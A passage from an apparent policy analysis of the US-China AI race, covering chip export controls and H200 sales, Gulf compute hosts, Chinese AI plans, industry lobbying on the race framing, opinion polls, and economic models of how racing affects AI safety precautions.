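The controls also encouraged smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and more efficient software. Their role in China's drive to make its own chips is less clear. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China has put more than $150 billion into the industry since 2014, and in 2024 announced a further package worth up to $47.5 billion. The drive began eight years before the first ban on AI chips, so Beijing would probably have continued it without the ban. But the ban gave companies such as Alibaba and Tencent a commercial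 reason to buy Chinese chips that they might otherwise have avoided.

### The H200 experiment

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, spent years arguing against the controls. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes his view that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", which treats winning as a matter of market share. McGuire, who wants to preserve the American lead in compute, warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. He calculated that if four large Chinese companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

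The administration sided with Huang. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, and the government arranged to collect a 25 per cent tariff by routing the chips through the United States. The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the number shipped was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

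Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in late October. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval.

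An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100 and has better memory, so those 600,000 chips would add about a third to the AI compute inside China. Beijing was keeping them out even though Chinese companies were short of chips. This weakens Huang's argument, because American companies can keep a foreign market only if that country's government lets them sell there. It also counts against McGuire's claim that China's earlier refusal of H20 chips was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better ones, because Beijing refused most of the better chips it was then offered. McGuire could still be right if Beijing is holding out for Nvidia's newest chips, or if it relents and lets the stockpile in.

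Both men treated Washington's decision as the one that mattered, but Beijing restricted the supply of H200s more than Washington did for most of 2026. It apparently puts its chip industry's long-term interests ahead of its AI companies' needs this year. Supporters of controls can take some comfort that the large influx of chips they feared did not come. But if Chinese protectionism works and Huawei's chips improve, the United States will lose both the Chinese market and its leverage over China.

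The rule of November 2026 deals with chips that Chinese companies rent. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold is:

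12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750 H100s

Companies training leading models use many thousands of chips, so the rule covers any site large enough to be useful for that training. By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips make up more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies. Data centres already serving them above the threshold must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue. If strictly enforced, the rule could reduce China's access to compute more than any measure since the original ban. Enforcement will be harder than checking chip shipments at a port, because a customer can rent through a subsidiary or a middleman.

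The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies. A Malaysian company may now have to wait for permission to import chips that an American company operating in Malaysia can import after filing a report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions. The rule will also tend to give American companies control of more of the region's data centres.

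### Whether compute hosts resemble OPEC

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare compute hosts with OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and assume that a host could credibly take its share of supply offline. They think even a single-digit share would be enough, and the history of oil gives this some support. In late 1973 Arab producers withheld roughly 7 per cent of the world's oil, and the price about quadrupled within months.

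The Gulf could plausibly reach such a share. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. If the whole Abu Dhabi campus were running by then and Humain met its target, together they would have nearly 7 gigawatts, or close to 7 per cent of the total. The campus's first 200 megawatts now come to less than 1 per cent.

A country that hosts AI data centres might have more power than an oil exporter in one respect. Governments keep emergency oil reserves, but nobody can stockpile AI services, so customers would feel a shutdown immediately. They could recover quickly by moving their work to data centres elsewhere if those had spare capacity, but they probably would not while chips are scarce.

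The comparison with oil is weaker on the cost of withholding supply. An exporter that stops pumping can sell the same oil later. By Carnegie's estimates, a one-gigawatt site with new chips would lose nearly $2 billion of revenue for each month it was off, and the chips would keep ageing. If a foreign company owned the site, it would bear most of that loss, but it would also take the episode into account when deciding where to build next.

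An oil exporter also doesn't need its customers' permission to keep producing oil. A compute host needs new chips every few years and new versions of models every few months, and the customers that supply them can refuse. The host could seize the buildings and chips in a crisis, which would matter in a short war, but the equipment would steadily become outdated.

The UAE is a useful test because Emirati companies own much of the AI infrastructure there, yet the country still depends on its chip supplier. G42's executives have held early talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake. Experts Hancock cites see this partly as an effort to keep access to advanced chips after 2027. If a wealthy owner is considering giving up control to secure chips, its supplier has the stronger position.

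That position depends on the customer having no other supplier. Buyers have learned from the reversals since 2022 that an American president can grant or withdraw access within months, so even those who prefer Nvidia have a reason to look elsewhere. After the oil shock of the 1970s, importers drilled in Alaska and the North Sea and built nuclear plants. China is already developing alternative supplies of chips, but the UAE can't do so yet. Instead it has bought influence with its suppliers by investing in American data centres, and MGX is backing a separate project of more than $30 billion in France.

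Iran's drone and missile attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf showed another limit to the comparison. Iran did not own, host or supply the data centres, but it disrupted their services for months. A host country can gain leverage by threatening to shut data centres down only while it can also promise to keep them running.

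## Plans, lobbying and polls: who treats AI as a race

The argument for building faster assumes that China is racing too, but Beijing's actions suggest it is not in a hurry to build the most capable AI. In 2026 it held up Nvidia's H200 chips in Hong Kong while Chinese AI companies were short of chips, and its published plans mostly set targets for using AI. American companies and officials have talked of a race with China since at least 2017, often while asking for money, contracts or lighter regulation.

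### What China's plans aim for

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, once wrote about AI in openly competitive terms. Its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) called AI "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date largely from this plan. The plan's numerical targets were commercial, with the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030, or about 21 per cent a year.

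The Council also had domestic reasons for wanting AI, such as an ageing population and slower economic growth. It expected AI to help officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so keep society stable. This supports the fear that Beijing will use AI for repression.

The AI+ Initiative, which China's State Council announced in *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), is mainly a plan for adoption. The Council's target is for more than 70 per cent of the country to be using AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include phones, cars, home appliances and watches, so China could meet much of these targets as people replace their old phones. The Council also wants AI used in farming, factories, schools, hospitals, elder care, public security and the policing of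 the internet. The document does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

One item does resemble the American argument about infrastructure. The Council wants better Chinese AI chips, very large computing clusters, and joint planning of compute, electricity and networks. But it wants them to support adoption, which is close to the policy that follows from Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion. If Ding is right about how countries gain power, a China that ignores AGI and puts ordinary AI to work in every factory could be a more serious competitor than one racing to build superintelligence.

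China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and passed the legislature in March 2026, does mention AGI. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls this the first explicit reference in a major national policy document. The planners wrote only that China would "explore development paths" for AGI. Trivium China takes the wording as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that today's methods are the only route to AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, by AI Safety in China, finds that much of the rest repeats the AI+ Initiative almost word for word, and a commentary in Caixin Global (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

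Other readers found the plan more ambitious. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stresses the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Trivium China places that phrase in a section on technological self-reliance. Leadership and self-reliance overlap, because a country under export controls can't lead in AI for long without making its own chips. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, wrote shortly before the plan's adoption that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, she expected planners to bet heavily on robots and other AI systems, and warned that enthusiasm would not guarantee success.

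China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme is its closest equivalent to the American idea of a national build-out. It moves computing work from the crowded east coast to western provinces with spare land and cheap power. According to Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026), building and running a data centre in the west costs 50 to 70 per cent as much as in the east. Companies are supposed to train models and store data in the west, and keep services that need an instant response near their users. Officials outlined the programme in May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't have started as a response to the American boom in language models. Coal still supplies about 70 per cent of the electricity Chinese data centres use, so in practice it isn't a clean-energy programme.

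The Chinese state's contribution looks modest. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) cites a State Council announcement that China had invested more than $6.1 billion in the main computing hubs. By Epoch AI's estimates, that would pay for about a sixth of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Companies add much more. Li reports that in August 2026 two cities in Inner Mongolia signed 13 projects worth $20.3 billion, with partners including ByteDance's cloud business and the chip designer Cambricon. Officials project that Chinese computing centres will use about 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, up from 170 billion in 2025. An American government laboratory's reference case for American data centres in 2030 is 649 billion. China therefore plans to build on an American scale, even if its stated purpose is different and its chips are less efficient.

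### Unwilling or unable

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They report that most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, that its leaders have not made it a national target, and that there is no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

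The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money for it than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. In written testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cites reports that Alibaba would exceed the $50 billion it had planned to spend over three years, and that large American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in 2026 alone.

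State funding narrows this gap only slightly. *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026) describes a state-backed venture fund of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, for AI, robotics and other new technologies. If the fund spent it all on AI over the plan's five years, it would spend about $30 billion a year, less than a twentieth of the American figure.

Low spending might reflect a lack of interest or a lack of chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, points out that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named the shortage of advanced chips as the main limit on their ambitions. Chinese interest in efficient models and wide adoption may also be a sensible response to that shortage, and could change if it ended.

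Beijing's voluntary choices are better evidence of what it wants. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that Chinese leaders have pressed AI laboratories to use domestic hardware. When DeepSeek turned to Huawei's chips, it reportedly ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limited software. If officials had thought that a few months' lead in AGI would decide the century, they would have let DeepSeek use the best chips it could get.

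A government that expected a contest of several decades might also accept worse models now to avoid depending on anyone later. The evidence counts strongly against a Chinese sprint to AGI but much less against long-term rivalry. It also does not rule out military competition. Chinese officers and military experts write of "intelligentized warfare" and call it a focal point of competition between major powers.

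Beijing's attitude could also change quickly. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes Chinese AI companies as fierce commercial rivals that the state can still direct when it sees a vital interest at stake. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that officials told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese companies still let anyone download many of their best models. The paper warns that China may feel forced to race if the American story that AI is a race takes hold.

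### Chinese critics and Chinese boasts

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that the story of an AI race already does harm by hiding how much the two countries share, from supply chains and researchers to freely available software, and by leading officials to interpret a precaution as an attack. Xiao particularly worries that if an AI system fails and damages a network in the other country, the victims may be unable to tell the failure from sabotage and may have little time to find out.

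Xiao considers a grand treaty unrealistic and proposes smaller steps: exchanges on how to test AI for safety, joint exercises simulating accidents, agreed definitions, and a way for the governments to contact each other after an incident. These steps do not require much goodwill, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up hotlines without trusting each other. Xiao probably puts too much blame on the word "race", because export controls and military planning would make the American and Chinese governments suspicious of each other whatever the contest was called. Chinese critics of the race framing also have a national interest in its decline, since it helps to justify keeping chips from China.

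Chinese state media use the same language when it flatters China. Li, in the Global Times, calls a secure electricity supply a ticket to the "finals" of the AI race, and *Beijing Review* has a section headed "No power, no AI". Both pieces are in English and concern the AI input in which China is strongest. Mariel Povolny argues in Tech Policy Press that both governments benefit from the drama of a race, because the Communist Party can present DeepSeek as proof of Chinese prowess and the Trump administration can use it to justify a wartime economy built around AI.

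*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that American-linked actors constructed and promoted the race story almost entirely by themselves. He means a race to superintelligence and lasting world dominance, and he seems to be right about that version. But the Global Times also promotes the simpler story that the United States and China are competing and that electricity will help decide the result.

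### How American companies have used the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh has studied talk of an AI race since 2018, when he and Cave warned of its risks in *An AI race for strategic advantage*. He and three co-authors have now traced how American technology companies use it, and one of them summarises the study in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). The study draws on advertisements, company papers, congressional hearings and lobbying campaigns, and compares what people said about China with what they wanted from the government. Through examples, the article establishes that companies with something to gain often made the argument, but not how much of their lobbying relied on it.

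The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had collected similar cases in a 2023 analysis of American policy debates. The table combines examples from both.

| Year | Speaker | Claim about China | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in public funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Limits on facial recognition would put American companies behind | Lighter regulation |
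| 2019 | Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook | China would not break up its own technology companies | No break-up of Facebook |
| 2022 | US Chamber of Commerce | The country was in a global race to lead in AI | Changes to a federal privacy bill, or its defeat |
| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | A California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
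| 2025 | OpenAI | China came up more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan | Faster data centre construction, government customers and looser copyright rules |

Altman made his claim to American intelligence officials, one of whom later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Sandberg's prediction also held up poorly. Chinese regulators soon fined Alibaba and Tencent, and China passed data protection laws while the United States still had no general federal one. In 2021, twelve former American security officials warned in a letter that antitrust bills would help China. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or otherwise linked to large technology companies.

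In a 2025 analysis, AI Now argues that companies first used the idea of an AI race to resist regulation, and later also to seek subsidies, government contracts and help with infrastructure. The same idea now also hurts Nvidia and Oracle, which lose sales when Washington uses it to justify export limits.

Companies now cite the race to support opposite policies, so citing it cannot settle their disagreement. Amodei said in September 2025 that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). At the same event Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay restricted but saw an opportunity to spread American technology worldwide. Each position suited the speaker's company, but the two also had different ideas of winning.

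Congress has largely adopted the framing of AI as a race. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often linked unrestricted development with American values, and that several senators then repeated the link. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying that America must beat China. It also finds that Beijing is comparably, though not identically, willing to give up regulation for the sake of competition.

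Writing on an "AI cold war" has followed a similar course. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic works published by 2024, along with official and think-tank documents. They trace the phrase to an October 2018 *Wired* article. Writers who accept the narrative mostly argue that AI has both civilian and military uses and that armies are investing heavily in it. Critics reply that the narrative exaggerates Chinese strength, serves technology companies and military contractors, makes research cooperation harder, and leaves out the rest of the world. Because He and Heeks searched for the phrase, their sample probably includes more writers with strong views on it than a sample of all research on AI and security would.

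### Motives and truth

A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. OpenAI was asking for loan guarantees when it reported how much power capacity China was adding, and its figure was correct. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, was seeking military contracts when he warned of China's growing abilities, and Chinese models are now only months behind American ones.

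Critics have been wrong about China too. One reviewed publication cited a count of notable models, 61 from the United States and 15 from China, as evidence that China was far behind. Other critics recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials greatly overestimated Soviet forces. The comparison is a useful warning about secret arsenals, but researchers can download and test many Chinese models.

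Critics of the race framing also have funding ties or policy goals related to the debate. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research groups behind the Biden administration's chip controls. Food & Water Watch's *The Real "AI Race" Isn't With China* (2026) calls the race a myth that lets technology companies build data centres without restraint. The group opposes data centres for environmental reasons.

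People with no AI company to promote also make the argument. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the breakthrough AI of late 2022. Many people would have been alarmed for reasons unrelated to any American company's profits. But their alarm would not have settled whether the right response was to build power plants, restrict chips or agree on safety rules.

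### What the argument has won

Requests that invoke China have had mixed results, although Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| More money for military AI | The Pentagon's annual request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 |
| No new antitrust or general privacy laws for technology companies | Congress did not pass the bills of 2021 and 2022 |
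| Defeat of California's safety-testing bill | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| Emergency energy powers | Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 |
| Keeping coal plants open | The Energy Department has ordered plants to run past their closing dates since May 2025 |
| Faster federal permits for data centres | Trump ordered them in July 2025 |
| A ban on state AI laws | The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1, and an executive order went only part of the way |
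| A copyright exemption for training AI | The White House left it out of the AI Action Plan |

The energy requests succeeded most clearly. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office. Three days later he told the World Economic Forum that competition with China meant the United States would need to double its energy supply for AI, and that he would use emergency powers to get power plants built quickly. In April 2025 he ordered officials to look for places where coal plants could supply AI data centres. In May the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, about a week before it was due to close.

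Keeping a coal plant open appeals to proponents because the plant already has a grid connection and can supply power at once. But the department's order cited the risk of a regional power shortage that summer, a reason that applied whether or not any data centre needed the electricity. Trump had also been promising to save coal since his 2016 campaign, long before chatbots needed power, so in this case the AI race was a new reason for an existing policy.

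The July 2025 order on permits covers large projects, including data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews and make federal land available. This will save time for some developers, but many American projects are waiting for grid studies, transformers and turbines, which a federal permit does not provide.

The argument met resistance when its supporters used it against state AI laws. Cruz wanted Congress to put beating China ahead of regulating AI, and the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements warning that varying state laws would help China surge ahead. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure in July, and Congress later left a similar one out of its 2026 defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the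 Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies got much less than they had asked for.

OpenAI argued for a copyright exemption by saying that Chinese developers would train on whatever they liked, so American companies needed the same freedom for national security. Trump spoke sympathetically about this when he launched the Action Plan, but the plan does not deal with copyright, which left the question to the courts. Authors and publishers have the organisation and money to lobby against an exemption, as did the state governors who fought the ban on their states' laws, but few groups of comparable strength opposed faster permits.

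The argument can also delay a policy late in the process. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order because he feared it would weaken the American lead over China. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Trump Delays AI Executive Order Amid Fears US Could Lose Ground* (2026), the order was to create a voluntary framework for developers to coordinate with the government before releasing very advanced models. A voluntary framework seems unlikely to have reduced that lead much.

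This doesn't prove that talk of a race caused the decisions, because the companies that made the argument also gave money. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally, and a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $100 million. A member of Congress who votes for faster permits may be motivated by competition with China, by donors or by jobs at home.

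### Polls and local opposition

Most Americans seem willing to accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to out-compete China in technology, 80 per cent of adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Only 9 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible with fewer rules. An Axios Harris poll the same year found that 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time. People might answer differently if a pollster told them that caution meant losing to China.

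In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults to test how messages about an AI arms race affect opinion, and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Everyone in the experiment read that the United States and China were beginning such a race. Some also read an argument appealing to national advantage, the danger of war or common humanity. On average, people mildly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and also that it should work hard to cooperate with China. Most did not seem to notice a conflict between the two. Those who had read about the danger of war favoured cooperation over investment.

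The result suggests that support for racing is shallow and depends on which risks people have in mind. But the survey came before ChatGPT, the export controls and the data centre boom, and it measured opinions minutes after people read a short text. It provides little evidence of how years of speeches and advertisements affect voters.

Opinion on local data centres is more divided. In September 2025 a poll by the news site Heatmap found that 44 per cent of Americans would welcome one nearby and 42 per cent would oppose it. Li cites research finding that local resistance blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars' worth of American projects in 2025, and that the figure later rose above $130 billion. According to *Beijing Review*, concerns about electricity bills, water use and strain on the grid had made data centres a campaign issue by the midterm elections of November 2026.

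Some proponents believe China is stirring up opposition to American data centres. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, reports OpenAI's finding that people in China had used its models in apparent influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. The head of the American Edge Project has likewise accused China of coordinating a campaign to stop Americans building data centres. Such operations are worth exposing, but this evidence doesn't show that they changed many minds. Residents can judge the effect on their electricity bills for themselves, and OpenAI has an interest in the dispute because it needs the data centres they are resisting.

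The need to beat China is also a weak argument for putting a data centre at any particular site. People who accept that the United States must build more than China can still want the data centre in the next county, where it would add just as much to the national total.

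## Models of racing and safety

Most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. Proponents of the race with China say that a clear democratic lead leaves room for such caution, while critics say that the effort to win removes it. Researchers have built mathematical models of how racing affects safety, and several companies and governments faced the question in practice in 2026.

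### Whether a lead buys caution

A company that spends two months testing a model will lose first place if its closest rival is one month behind, but will stay well ahead if the rival is a year behind. Aschenbrenner's plan to spend six months of a two-year lead on safety checks follows this reasoning. Phillips-Robins and colleagues claim less, writing that democracies in the lead would "have a shot" at making transformative AI safe. They want members of their coalition to do safety research together and adopt common standards for reporting incidents.

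Arbel and Tokson think that racing makes AI less safe whoever is ahead. They argue that companies in ordinary competition would take time to test their systems, if only to avoid lawsuits, but that a race pressures them to hurry or gives them an excuse to. They quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." American models were ahead when both men spoke, so the lead had evidently not made them more willing to wait. A proponent could answer that the lead was only a few months.

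### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has three main ingredients:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI.
- **Safety** is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **Enmity** is how much a team minds another team winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it would mind a disaster).

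Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus enmity to everyone else. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The follower can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, and the difference must be larger than the leader's lead in capability. It therefore compares two options:

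value of letting the leader win = leader's safety × (1 − enmity)

value of overtaking = just under (leader's safety − lead)

Overtaking is worth more when the leader's safety exceeds the lead divided by enmity. A leader that is more careful than this will lose the race, and one that is less careful takes a risk for nothing. So the leader chooses:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

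Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that at this level the follower's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk.

The model measures a lead and safety in the same units. If full precautions would delay a project by ten months, a lead of 0.3 is three months and a lead of 0.6 is six months. These leads are close to estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones.

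| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Proponents are right that a bigger lead helps. At an enmity of 1, doubling the lead reduces the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent. But halving enmity reduces it by the same amount, which supports the critics. If a campaign to double the lead also doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster stays at 40 per cent.

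Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity enters the calculation above. If the United States leads, the relevant enmity is therefore how much Beijing minds an American victory. Proponents who promise the winner lasting dominance over its rivals give Beijing a reason to mind very much. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the White House's talk of "global dominance" made it hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark is thin evidence, but an increase in enmity of this kind would reduce the safety gained from the same lead.

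The formula is also the same for democracies and dictatorships, so a Chinese lead of 0.6 would be as safe as an American one. Proponents need a further argument for preferring an American lead on safety grounds, such as the Carnegie paper's claim that authoritarian officials hide failures.

A more serious difficulty for proponents is that companies choose the precautions, and the leading American companies keep overtaking one another, so the front-runner's lead is often close to zero. If precaution equals the lead divided by the level of enmity, a lead of zero means no precaution, however far behind China is. A national lead therefore leaves room for caution only if something stops American companies from racing each other.

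Armstrong and colleagues also found that more competitors and more information usually increase the danger. By their formulas, two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities vary over a range equal to the capability a team gives up by taking complete precautions, face a 50 per cent chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability and 67 per cent if everybody knows them all. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. Information raises the risk in this model because teams that learn they are close together cut their precautions.

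### What the model leaves out

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the 2013 model as a static game, in which each competitor chooses its safety level once. Several other simplifications affect the result.

| Missing from the model | Likely effect on the leader's safety |
|---|---|
| Repeated play | Could raise it, if each side answers restraint with restraint |
| Leaking knowledge | Lowers it, because the lead shrinks |
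| Agreements | Could raise it above the level either side would choose alone |
| Verification | Could raise it, by making agreements easier to trust |
| Accidents that harm only one side | Could raise it, because a rival can wait to see whether the leader fails |

*To regulate or not* (2019) adds repeated rounds of development and assumes that an accident harms only the careless developer. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), carelessness also endangers only the careless player's winnings. Against a safe rival, a player who is always safe can expect to earn 59, while one who always cuts corners can expect 121.6 if no accident happens. Cutting corners therefore has the higher expected winnings unless the chance of an accident is above 51.5 per cent. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, each player does best by matching the other,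 so two safe players will stay safe and two unsafe players will stay unsafe. These percentages come from the payoffs the researchers chose and are not estimates of the danger of real AI.

The experiment's main finding was that falling behind drives unsafe choices. Another gap in the 2013 model is that it leaves out the harm these choices can cause. In the model, a follower with an enmity of 1 ends up taking no precautions, but does no harm because only the winner builds an AI. Real companies that are behind still train and release powerful models, so export controls that widen the American lead could make American companies safer and Chinese companies more reckless.

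### A model in which tied rivals hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company's AI is no further along than safety research. Once it gets ahead, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and it usually becomes more likely as the gap grows.

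The companies can race, or they can "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research. If the yearly risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, two tied companies both do better by pacing when:

yearly risk of disaster > (1 − speed of safety research) × yearly profit growth when both race

Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both companies race, and safety research advances half as fast as AI does at full speed. Racing then adds 10 percentage points to annual growth, so both companies gain from pacing if racing carries a risk of more than about 10 per cent a year.

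A company that expects its rival to race may not want to stop alone, so pacing is not guaranteed. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Faster safety research makes pacing easier but never eliminates the possibility of a race.

In the 2013 model, a tie is the worst case, since a lead of zero means no safety. In the newer model, tied companies can hold back indefinitely without an agreement, because each can see the other's actions and respond. Information about rivals also becomes helpful. If companies keep their new models secret for a time, one can build up a lead before its rival notices, which makes it more tempting to stop holding back. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the risk is high, companies want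 to stop if their rivals stop, but poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition, in which each holds out for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies and say only that their results might apply to the United States and China. They also assume that everyone knows how far AI can safely go at any moment. Nobody knows this about real AI, so two governments could sincerely disagree about whether they had passed the safe limit.

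Other recent models are more pessimistic. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country cares only about its own capability and its rival's, so whichever pauses alone loses security, and both cut safety to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, because the countries don't count a disaster as a loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes the harm from a disaster and still finds that countries may race even when they expect to lose by racing, because letting the other side go first would be worse. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. As an example, it describes the United States and China as both accelerating towards AGI, but Beijing's plans and its treatment of imported chips make that doubtful for China.

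### The security dilemma and the risk of attack

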